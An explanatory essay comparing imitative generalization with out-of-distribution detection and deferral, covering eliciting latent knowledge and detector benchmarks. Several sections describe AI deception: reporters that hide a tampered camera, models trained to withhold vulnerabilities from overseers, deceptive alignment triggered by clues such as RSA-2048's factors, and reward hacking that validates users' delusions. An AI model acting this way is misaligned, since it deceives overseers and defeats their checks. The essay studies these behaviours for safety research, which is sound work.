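# Detecting distribution shift and deferring to humans, compared with learning a human prior

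## Where people can check an AI's answers and where they cannot

Most machine-learning systems that answer questions learn from examples. Developers collect questions with answers that people have supplied or confirmed, and adjust a model until its outputs match those answers. The finished system is then given questions that nobody answered in advance, including some for which nobody involved could tell a right answer from a wrong one. How it answers these depends on more than the examples. AI safety researchers have proposed two different approaches to this problem. One is to use human judgement to help choose what the system learns, and the other is to have the system detect when a question differs from the ones people checked, and then stop or ask a human.

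Both proposals start from two sets of questions, which Barnes (2021) calls D and D′ in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a description of her work with Paul Christiano at the AI company OpenAI. The checked set, D, holds the questions with verified answers, which developers use for training. The target set, D′, holds the questions they want the system to answer, which come without answers and may be of a different kind. Barnes writes that "we can only train on questions that humans are able to answer", but notes that this is a simplification. Developers can also reward a model on questions where people can only recognise a good answer, or a good explanation of one, and they can run experiments to settle questions nobody can yet answer. She expects such methods to enlarge D, but not enough to cover everything a model may learn from unlabelled data.

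### What a random sample guarantees

Suppose that D and D′ are both random draws from one large pool of questions. Statisticians call such draws i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Developers can then hold back part of D, count the model's errors on it, and expect about the same error rate on D′. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says how close the match is. For a fixed model tested on n held-back questions, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most

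2 · exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 held-back questions, the two rates are within about 4.3 percentage points of each other at 95 per cent confidence, and with 10,000 they are within about 1.4. The formula does not depend on how the model reaches its answers. A model that relies on an absurd rule gets the same guarantee as one that relies on a sensible rule, because the absurd rule will work about as often on this pool as it did in the test.

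The guarantee covers only average performance. A model that fails disastrously on one question in a million will complete a 10,000-question test without a disastrous failure about 99% of the time, so rare failures need separate remedies.

It also stops holding as soon as D′ comes from somewhere else. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training cases and that of the cases met in use. Plaut (2026) gives a medical example in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley. Neural networks that had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-back X-rays from the first. He argues that systems in general use will always meet such shifts. No training set covers every situation, and new situations keep arising after training ends.

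### Two rules that fit equally well

In Barnes's running example, developers want a model that names dog breeds from photographs. Every husky in D stands on snow, while some of the huskies in D′ stand on grass. The available labellers are familiar with dogs but do not know the breeds, and there is no guidebook to give them.

At least two rules explain the husky labels in D. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. The other is that a picture shows a husky if its bottom half has many white pixels. The two rules give the same answers on D but disagree on a picture of a husky in a meadow.

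More data of the same sort does not help, as a line of Bayesian arithmetic makes plain. A reasoner who scores each rule by its plausibility beforehand and by how well it fits D computes, up to a constant shared by all rules,

log P(rule | D) = log P(rule) + Σ log P(label | photo, rule),

where the sum runs over the photographs in D. If two rules predict every label in D equally well, their sums are equal, whether D holds fifty snowy huskies or fifty million. The whole difference between their scores lies in the prior, log P(rule).

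A neural network has no explicit prior, but its inductive bias plays the same part. The architecture, the training algorithm and the point at which training stops make some rules easier to learn than others. Barnes thinks it unlikely that a typical network's bias favours the wolf-like dog over the white pixels. That case is made up, but similar failures occur in experiments. Plaut describes one in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin while jumping gaps and avoiding enemies. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end the agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still cleared the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it went past the coin to the right-hand wall.

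Plaut argues against trying to fix this with a bias that always generalises correctly, using the example of a coffee-making robot trained only with clear worktops. If the robot is then used on a worktop with a vase on it, breaking the vase might be bad, harmless or even desirable. The training data are compatible with all three, so the robot needs some other source of information to tell which is right.

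### Knowledge that a model does not report

In the cases so far, the model has not learned the relevant lesson. A model may also have the information but leave it out of its answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use the term "latent knowledge" for what a model has learned about the world but does not necessarily report when asked.

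Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good because the diamond is still there, but others look good because a thief has put a fake on the pedestal or tampered with the camera. To predict those videos correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, even though the videos show nothing wrong.

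The obvious remedy is to ask. Developers attach a second output to the model, a "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope that it will answer correctly in harder scenes too. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator takes what the model has inferred about the room and converts it into human terms.
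- The human simulator takes the video and the actions, works out what a person watching would conclude, and outputs that.

The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer in every scene that people understood, so they have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. But if the diamond is stolen and the camera does not reveal the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

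This problem resembles the husky problem, with human opinion in place of the snow, but it is harder to solve. Anyone who knows dogs can distinguish the two husky rules by labelling a few huskies on grass. Labelling more scenes doesn't distinguish the two reporters if the person labelling them cannot see the tampering, because each label records that person's opinion, which is what the human simulator predicts. Christiano and colleagues point out that extra labels can even do harm, because once the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and fits the data better than the honest reporter does. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) gives a second reason for concern, which is that a system whose main task already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, whereas it may have to learn to translate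 its own internal model into language from scratch.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the situation as a graph of variables, only some of which the evaluator observes directly. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. For agents that act optimally under every possible shift, they prove two results about training on an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

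The theorem about a flawless evaluator covers training methods that are indifferent between all agents that perform optimally on the training distributions. Real training methods have inductive biases, and the theorem would not cover a method biased towards honest answers. The dispute is over whether such a bias exists. Christiano's conversations with machine-learning researchers gave him the impression that many of the optimists expect to find a way for sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. The theorem is not evidence against their view, but it shows that good feedback on D cannot by itself prove it.

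Experiments support parts of the worry. It is fairly well established that models can hold information their answers leave out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" language models in which simple linear classifiers, applied to a model's internal activations, recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. Extracting that information reliably is harder. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels, and also a classifier fitted to labelled statements from an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. When a prompt asked for political statements to be sorted by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Performance on school mathematics also fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with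 one of two proposed solutions, picked at random. No method was reliable. These were Llama 3.1 models, well behind the current frontier, so the exact scores matter less than the way the researchers identified the failures, which was by using true labels that nobody has for a real D′.

A model might also selectively withhold what it has found. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trained models to withhold software vulnerabilities when the overseer seemed unaware of them and to answer normally otherwise. The strongest of these models resisted elicitation much better than earlier test models. Finke trained the models to behave this way on purpose, so the result does not indicate how often ordinary training would produce the behaviour.

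### Unfamiliar inputs and uncheckable answers

The husky on grass and the hidden theft are both distribution shift in the broad sense. Plaut also counts the change from working under supervision to working without it. But anyone choosing a remedy has to treat the husky and the theft separately.

Each question x has a true answer y(x), and a given person would answer h(x). Developers choose the dataset D so that h(x) = y(x) for every question in it. An input x is unfamiliar when it looks unlike anything in D, but the person may still know the answer. For example, someone who knows dog breeds can easily recognise a husky on grass. An answer is uncheckable when h(x) is no longer a reliable guide to y(x), which can happen even when x looks ordinary.

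Friedl and colleagues describe a case where a person cannot check the answer. A model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. It then receives code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. This code may look like any other, but its correctness has become latent, meaning the engineer can no longer observe it. A detector that scores how unusual an input looks could miss this code and flag the husky on grass, which a knowledgeable person could easily label.

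The two conditions can also occur together. In the SmartVault, a powerful system may choose a long, intricate sequence of actions that is unlike anything in training but whose result looks normal to the people watching through the camera.

Whether an answer can be checked also depends on who is checking it. Barnes's labellers do not know the breeds, so they cannot check an answer about the photograph on grass until someone tells them what a husky looks like. A dog breeder could check it, though the photograph would still be unfamiliar. Better instruments can also make more answers checkable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus but which remained latent for them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. They doubt that every fact of interest will ever become observable in this way.

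### Supplying a better prior

If the prior decides between rules that fit D equally well, one response is to replace the network's accidental prior with a human one. People who have never heard of huskies still expect a breed name to refer to the animal and not to the ground under it. Barnes and Christiano's proposal, imitative generalization, is to search for a hypothesis that people find plausible and that helps them predict the labels in D. People then apply that hypothesis to a random sample from D′, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest. The model therefore generalises only within D′, where the i.i.d. guarantee holds, and people use their own judgement to get from D to D′. Barnes told Daniel Filan in an interview that the point of the scheme is to have machine learning generalise only where people can check the result, and to have the human prior inform the rest. In her post,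 she described it as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

### Noticing the shift and holding back

Plaut treats shifts, and the wrong guesses that follow from them, as unavoidable. He proposes that a system detect when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation and then act cautiously. It can defer, handing the case to an overseer whose answer or action then counts, or abstain, giving no answer or taking a safe default action. The coffee robot would ask about the vase, or leave the worktop alone until somebody came. It only needs to recognise that its training did not settle the owner's wishes, not guess them correctly. Constant supervision would in principle catch the same errors, but Plaut considers it impractical as the number of systems grows, and people may react too slowly to approve each action before it happens. If systems asked for help themselves, one person could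 look after many of them. Plaut grants that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking, so he offers the approach as a part of training and not as a monitor to catch such agents after release. He also grants that asking may become unworkable once there are too many systems for each supervisor, so part of his research concerns agents that have to be cautious with nobody to ask.

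## Imitative generalization: letting human judgement choose the hypothesis

Christiano published the idea behind imitative generalization in 2020, under the name "learning the prior". He started from a case that needs no machine learning. Suppose a planning office has a record, D, of past forecasting questions and their outcomes, and a list, D′, of questions about the coming years. If both are short, the office can hire someone to study D and answer every question in D′. If only D is short, that person can answer a random sample of D′, and a model can learn to imitate those answers on the rest. But if D holds billions of examples, nobody can study it, so the office needs a way to condense it into something a person can use.

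In imitative generalization, an automated search does the condensing. It looks for a hypothesis z, which people then use to answer questions. In the simplest case, z is a few pages of background material. For forecasting, it might contain rules for extrapolating trends, assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. Someone using z only has to think about one question at a time.

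### The procedure

Barnes sets out the training in four steps, which for the dog photographs run as follows:

1. People judge how plausible different sets of labelling instructions are, before seeing how well they fit, and developers train a model to predict these judgements. People also judge how likely each label in D would be if a given set of instructions were correct, and developers train a model to predict that too.
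2. A search looks for the instructions z* with the highest total of human plausibility and fit to D.
3. While the search runs, people judge the instructions it is currently producing, and developers retrain both models on the new judgements.
4. People receive z* and a random sample of photographs from D′, and judge how likely each label is. Developers train a further model to imitate these judgements and run it on the rest of D′.

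The total that the search maximises is

score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the questions x in D and their verified answers y. Prior(z) is the plausibility that people give to z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepted z would give to the answer y.

People cannot report log probabilities directly, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two hypotheses, or which of two labels, is more likely, and fitting the models to their choices. The search adds the log prior to the log likelihood, so the prior must measure how much more plausible one hypothesis is than another, on the same scale as the likelihood, rather than only rank them.

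Each of the three models should receive only inputs like those it was trained on. One predicts human judgements about photographs from D, another predicts judgements about photographs from D′, and the third predicts judgements about the hypotheses that the search visits. People can judge random samples of all of these, because they don't need a verified answer to decide what a set of instructions implies about a photograph. Each model's error rate can then be measured on held-out human judgements, as in ordinary i.i.d. learning. The labeller generalizes from snow to grass by reading "large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and applying it to an animal in a meadow.

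Developers need the retraining in step 3 because the search changes the distribution of hypotheses as it runs. If the model of the human prior overrates some odd class of hypotheses, the search drifts towards that class because its members get high scores. Retraining the model on fresh human judgements corrects the error.

All three models learn to predict what people would judge, not to match the truth about huskies, so memorising facts about D does not improve them. Such a fact can raise the score only by going into z and changing how people label. In a simpler scheme, developers train a model to answer questions and explain itself, and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but the explanation may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In imitative generalization, by contrast, people work out the answers from z, so a z that omitted the real reasons would fit D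 badly.

### How much a prior can outweigh

Suppose scores closer to zero are better, and people give the instruction "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" a log prior of −12 and the white-pixel rule −30. On 100 photographs from D, labellers who follow the wolf-like description reach a log likelihood of −50, and those who follow the white-pixel rule reach −45. The white-pixel rule might fit slightly better if, say, the description also matches malamutes, and the malamutes in D seldom stand on snow.

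| Photographs in D | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 − 50 = −62 | −30 − 45 = −75 |
| 360 | −12 − 180 = −192 | −30 − 162 = −192 |
| 1,000 | −12 − 500 = −512 | −30 − 450 = −480 |

The sensible rule starts with a prior score 18 higher than the white-pixel rule's, but the white-pixel rule gains 0.05 on it with every photograph. With 100 photographs, the sensible rule still scores 13 higher. If the rate of fit stays the same, the scores are equal at 360 photographs, and the white-pixel rule scores 32 higher at 1,000.

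The people in this example find the sensible rule about 66 million times as plausible as the absurd one. The absurd rule gives the correct label a typical probability of 64 per cent, against 61 per cent for the sensible rule, and over 360 photographs that small advantage cancels the prior. So a human prior can decide between rules that fit the data about equally well, but enough data will outweigh it if one rule fits consistently better. Christiano designed the scheme for a D of billions of examples, over which small advantages can add up much further.

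Barnes's two rules tie on D, so the prior determines which is chosen. When rules do not tie, the best protection is to have a better candidate hypothesis. For example, instructions could describe the wolf-like dog and add that nearly all the huskies in this collection were photographed on snow. People might give these instructions a log prior of −16, and labellers could fit D with them as well as with the white-pixel rule. The instructions would then score −61 on 100 photographs and −466 on 1,000, higher than both rival rules in both cases, and a labeller would know to disregard the snow in photographs from elsewhere. The outcome depends on whether the search finds such a hypothesis, as well as on how people rank the ones it finds.

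Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists use a prior when they prefer the simple ones. Science mostly collects more data, which enters the score through the likelihood. This responds to the objection that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, and that this is why we need science. People could also adopt a neural network's prior if they came to believe it was better than theirs.

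### The link to Bayesian updating

The score is the same Bayesian sum used for the two husky rules, with people's judgements supplying both terms. If those judgements are consistent, z* is the hypothesis people would find most probable after learning from all of D, which none of them has time to read.

Statisticians call this a maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical walk-through of the scheme, points out that Christiano intended more than this, because his z can describe a range of possibilities, for instance that a disease's reproduction number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3. The prior term then becomes a penalty for how far z departs from what people believed beforehand, and Barnes notes that with this change the procedure matches a correct Bayesian update on D. *Notes* doubts that the concrete descriptions of the scheme yield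 anything except a MAP estimate. Keeping several hypotheses is useful for other reasons, but it would not help the sensible rule above, because the odds against that rule at 1,000 photographs are about 80 trillion to one.

### What form a hypothesis can take

Text is the obvious choice for z, and Barnes sees several difficulties with it. A person may need an impractical amount of time to work through a long text. Words do not change smoothly, so the search has no gradient to follow, whereas neural network training always does. Her greatest worry is that language may convey some kinds of knowledge poorly. Explaining in words how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone examples. Diagrams could help with dogs because people see well, but it is much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

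Her alternative is a neural network with written annotations describing what its parts do. An annotation might state that neuron 327 indicates dog ears and that the final neuron indicates a husky. A labeller who trusts the annotations runs the network on a new photograph and reads off the results. Developers can start from a network already trained on D and adjust the weights and the annotations together.

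The annotations may be false, though. If somebody labels a snow detector "husky detector", the result fits D just as well. To catch this, the human prior has to reflect people's judgement of whether the network's structure makes sense of the annotations. A person who saw that the "husky detector" fired whenever the snow detector did, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, could reject the annotation as implausible.

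An annotated network also lets people leave some parts unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. With text alone, that person would need an enormous document that included instructions for calculating edges from individual pixels. The task becomes manageable with circuits annotated as detecting floppy ears or fluffy coats.

This brings the scheme close to "microscope AI", a proposal in which developers train a network, use interpretability tools to extract what it has learned, and give people the findings without using the network itself. Imitative generalization searches directly for a human-readable representation, whereas microscope AI extracts one after training. Both require that whatever the network has learned can be expressed in a form people can read.

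### When nobody can read the whole hypothesis

Christiano first imagined z as a library of books, far too large for anyone to read, or even as text that exists only as another model's output. He proposed two ways for people to use it. In debate, two models argue over what to predict about a question if everything in z is true. Each quotes short passages from z, and a person judges between them. In amplification, a person breaks a question into smaller ones and passes them to models trained to answer as that person would with the same kind of help.

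These helpers are also machine-learning models, and they could generalise badly from D to D′, which would bring back the original problem. Christiano proposed training a separate helper for each set, or one helper on both, so that no helper is run on D′ after being trained only on D.

Judging the prior of a very large z is harder than using z to label data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that a labeller with one photograph needs only the passages about similar dogs, while the prior concerns the whole of z. On the most direct reading, the prior is the probability that every statement in z is true, so a single statement that is certainly false makes it zero. A thousand independent statements, each 99 per cent certain, have a joint probability of about 0.00004. The search only compares scores, so a small number is not a problem in itself. But real statements support and contradict one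 another, and people would have to judge how thousands of them fit together while reading a few at a time. The alignment researchers Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger have looked for assumptions that would make this possible.

About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from the idea of a giant text condensed by a model. He now expected z to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training would produce. *Notes* concludes that imitative generalization may then amount to a version of microscope AI.

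### Keeping up with ordinary training

Developers could instead train a network on D and run it on D′. Christiano accepts that his scheme has to compete with that, and he lists two problems. One is that the search is difficult. Finding z* may be much harder than fitting a network to D. A model that predicts answers given any z may also be harder to learn than one that simply predicts answers, and developers have to find z* and train this model at the same time. He suggests letting people propose hypotheses or changes to the current one, training a model to imitate their proposals, and searching among its outputs. The model of people's answers also needs to be accurate only for hypotheses close to the current z, which makes it easier to learn.

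His other problem is that someone who reads a few pages of z will not forecast as well as someone who has practised on D for years, let alone as well as a network trained on all of it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) see no reason to believe that pure imitation would generalise beyond the capability of the people imitated. In Christiano's scheme those people have z* to help them, so performance is limited to what a person can do with z*, and raising that limit means allowing a larger and richer z. *Notes* compares this to a person who may consult Wikipedia for several hours before each answer. That person would far outperform an unaided one while still reasoning like a human, but it is hard to see how a model without Wikipedia could learn to imitate the result.

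Christiano was fairly optimistic about solving the machine-learning problems. He called the need to go beyond human level a central philosophical issue, and said his post was nowhere near a convincing argument that the approach is feasible.

### Experiments with readable hypotheses

Several groups have built parts of the scheme, mostly for other purposes. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) had a language model propose concepts in plain English for puzzles about numbers and sets, and weighted each concept by a prior and by its fit to the examples. Estimating the prior from people's judgements made the system generalise more like people and improved its average accuracy.

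Recent work applies the same mathematics to prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches that optimise fit alone tend to produce unintelligible strings. It describes a method of drawing prompts from a Bayesian posterior, which gives prompts that work and that people can read. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) uses the same formula as the score for z, with a language model supplying the prior. Starting from prompts written by an earlier automatic method, it raised average accuracy on 24 small tasks from 60.04 to 63.23 per cent. The largest gains came where the starting prompt had misdescribed the task. But in some cases accuracy fell while the score improved, because the search had overfitted a very small set of examples. The search also took a lot of computation.

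The prior in *BayesPO* measures how natural a prompt's wording is. "If the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, it shows a husky" is a natural sentence, so such a prior would do little to rule it out. Imitative generalization needs a prior that measures how believable people find a hypothesis, which is harder to collect.

The experiment closest to its safety purpose is by Biddulph and colleagues, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, who did the work in summer 2025 and updated their paper in June 2026. They built three environments whose reward could be exploited:

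- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions carried a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
- In conversations with simulated users who held false or speculative ideas, the reward favoured agreeing with those who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past.
- In a word game, the model had to criticise its own answers, and admitting a flaw could cost it reward.

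They then compared reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase its reward, with a prompt optimiser called GEPA, which changes the model's instructions and leaves its weights fixed. GEPA runs the model on many examples, has a second language model write better instructions based on the responses and rewards, and keeps the instructions that lead to the highest reward.

In all three environments, most of the prompts that led to frequent cheating described the cheating openly. The models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. One prompt for the conversations told the model to check whether the user was a sceptic or a believer, and to debunk or validate the idea accordingly. When the researchers had a language model delete such passages, cheating generally fell and performance on the intended task rose. This applies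 human-like judgement after the search, to edit the prompts, whereas imitative generalization would make that judgement part of the score.

The results also support the worry about competitiveness. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words.

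Readable text could also have effects that its wording did not reveal. After the editing, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the model endorse users' delusions. This could happen because a language model was following the prompt. In imitative generalization, people, or models trained to imitate them, follow z, and a person would be unlikely to read that instruction as an order to endorse delusions. The experiment also did not use the prompts to carry human judgement from a checked set to an uncheckable one. A reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* commented that it had big similarities to imitative generalization, and knew of no empirical work on imitative generalization.

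### What the i.i.d. steps leave open

Christiano claimed that in his scheme the generalisation comes entirely from human beliefs. A commenter objected that the final model has its own inductive bias. Two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human answers from D′, will almost certainly disagree on some of the remaining questions, and human beliefs cannot explain the difference. Christiano replied that he had meant generalisation from one distribution to another. Within D′, developers can collect as many human answers as they can pay for and measure how often the network disagrees with them.

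As in any i.i.d. test, rare failures can go undetected. Another commenter imagined a model trained on N human answers and then used on 10N questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of a catastrophic answer each time. There is about a 90 per cent chance that no such answer appears in training, and about a 63 per cent chance that at least one appears in use. Christiano agreed, and looked to remedies such as training on deliberately difficult inputs. He thought the scheme still helped, because those remedies depend on someone being able to tell which answers are good, and without the scheme nobody could.

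Christiano also expected an image classifier trained in his way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. His reason was that existing classifiers already imitate human labels.

I.i.d. data may also not exist outside theory. Hubinger argues that deployment always differs from training, if only because it comes later, and that no test can establish which distribution a data point came from. Christiano gives the example of RSA-2048, a number published as a challenge that nobody had factored. A model could answer well until its input contained the factors, from which it could infer that training was long over, and then behave differently. Shah likewise observes that giving a system an incentive to generalise as people do does not mean that it will. It could be pursuing power and answering as people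 would only while that served its purpose. *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees, finding no strong argument that the scheme removes this danger.

### Random checks and what they verify

Hubinger therefore thinks the scheme's distinctive benefit is that developers can check any answer on D′ by giving z* to a person and asking the same question. If the model cannot predict which answers they will check, a random sample is representative of its behaviour in use, however it was trained. If a thousand checks found no disagreement, developers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of disagreement was below about 0.3 per cent. He also thinks a deceptive model has less freedom when developers check it at random than when they trust it because they believe the data are i.i.d.

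Shah replied that this is ordinary validation. Developers randomly split the cases the model meets in deployment, collect human answers for one part, and apply the i.i.d. theorem to the other. He also doubted that random checks avoid the usual problems, since a model that can predict the checks or recognise the date can defeat them too. Hubinger largely accepted Shah's description of the simple case. They agreed that similarity between training data and later data matters mainly for capability, while similarity between checked and unchecked answers matters for safety.

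They still disagreed about an easier check, in which a person reads the model's justification and decides whether it is convincing, without working out the answer independently. Shah pointed out that this assumes people are convinced only of true things. Hubinger shared the concern but noted that debate already depends on a similar assumption.

Shah seems right that the statistics are the familiar ones. Hubinger's framing is still useful in practice, because it implies that developers should keep checking the model after release. Under either view, random checks compare the model with a person using z*, so they test how well the model imitates that person but not whether z* was a good choice. If the search has settled on the white-pixel rule, a labeller who follows it will mislabel a husky on grass, the model will make the same mistake, and every check will pass.

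### Whether imitating people is safe

The last step of the scheme trains an imitator of humans. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, and an imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to distinguish from one.

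Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some process inside the imitator taking over its behaviour. One is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which will discover that power helps with any goal. They answer that a planner inside an imitator computes what a human would plan. It outputs a plan, but the argument doesn't show that any part of the system would carry it out.

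The argument closest to the worries about rare failures concerns deceptive alignment, where a process with its own goals imitates people faithfully during training so as to survive until it can act. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, such a process would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its choices will have effects after training, and predicting people requires neither belief. Second, the process would be useless during training, because some other part of the network has to work out what a human would do and the deceptive process only approves the result. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually put the deceptive process's parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter say the second reply is not a knockdown argument, because it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to make where different parts share parameters.

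One could object to their main argument that nobody has ever had the chance to dominate the rest of humanity, so there is no record of what people would do with that chance. An imitator with abilities far beyond any human's would be in a situation that its training data do not cover. This matters for imitative generalization because the method is meant to give people knowledge that no person has had. The person being imitated has z*, which comes from an optimisation that does not imitate anyone. The argument also provides little evidence about whether an imitator's answers on D′ are correct.

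It also does not extend to systems that start as imitators and are then trained for reward. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as such a system's behaviour departs from the original imitator's. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty is no longer a reliable control when the original imitator is a Bayesian model predicting a trusted person's behaviour. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk, and want regulators to treat them separately from imitators.

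## Detecting inputs and answers that differ from the checked ones

A system that defers or abstains usually decides when to do so with an out-of-distribution detector. Developers pick a formula that scores how much a new case differs from the training cases, compute the score for held-out questions from D, and set a threshold above most of those scores. The system then flags any case that scores above the threshold and answers the rest itself.

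Researchers mostly evaluate detectors with two measures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar case as more unusual than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The second is a miss rate, the share of unfamiliar cases that pass when the threshold is set to let 95 per cent of familiar cases pass.

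Some detectors score the question or a network's internal representation of it. Others compare the answers of several models, or examine how one model produced its answer. Barnes's husky on grass is a hard case for all of them if the network has learned that white pixels mean husky.

### Confidence, distance and density

The simplest score is the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the most likely breed. The detector flags photographs for which this is low. If a network that has learned the white-pixel rule receives a photograph of a husky in a meadow, it finds few white pixels in the bottom half and gives husky a very low probability. D contains photographs of other breeds on grass, so the network may give one of them, such as German shepherd, a probability of 95 per cent. The detector doesn't flag this wrong answer, because confidence is low only when the network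 spreads probability across several breeds.

A second score measures distance from the training cases. Let e(x) be the network's representation of photograph x in the last layer before the output, μ_c the average representation of breed c in D, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how representations spread around those averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest breed is

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

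Dividing by the spread makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training cases vary little. But a network that recognises huskies by snow may have learned little about their ears and coat, so its representation of the husky in the meadow may be close to those of other dogs on grass.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced this failure with real images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles do not separate cats from dogs, and the distance score had an AUROC of 0.537.

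They also measured how much of the error comes from missing features and how much from using the features badly. For each of several image models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector couldn't train on the unfamiliar images, so they treated the classifier's performance as a ceiling. On a difficult set of unseen classes, even the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, had a ceiling below 0.95. Measuring distance along only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

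Confidence scores also did badly, missing more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average across 14 image models. Photographs like those in training made the models uncertain when they contained several objects, because more than one label was correct, and the scores could barely distinguish these photographs from images of unseen classes. But the models labelled pictures of striped textures as confidently as familiar images.

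Li and colleagues found the same problem in a language model, BART, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96.3 per cent of the time on familiar data. The detector passed 95 per cent of familiar inputs, but it also passed more than 95 and 92 per cent of the inputs from two other datasets, so it was close to useless. The consequences of missing an input differ between these two datasets. One poses the same task with sentences from other sources, so BART may still answer correctly. The other asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and none of BART's three labels fits that task.

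A third approach ignores the classifier and fits a generative model to the inputs in D, flagging any input that the model finds improbable. D contains plenty of dogs and plenty of grass, so a husky in a meadow need not look improbable. There is also a problem with the quantity itself. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from elsewhere are proportional to

p(x | elsewhere) / p(x | D),

and a model of D supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with numbers drawn from two bell curves of equal width, one centred on 0 for familiar cases and one centred on 2 for unfamiliar ones. A detector that knows the familiar curve exactly flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A detector that simply flags large values reaches 0.92, although the density model it corresponds to describes the familiar data terribly. If the unfamiliar curve were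 centred on −2, the same detector would score 0.08. A perfect description of D therefore doesn't say in which direction to look.

Developers can try to teach a network to detect unfamiliar data by showing it examples during training. One method adds an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Another method trains the network to be uncertain about a large set of outliers. This improved detection on most benchmarks with unseen classes, but reduced accuracy by more than ten per cent on altered images of familiar classes, where the original labels still applied.

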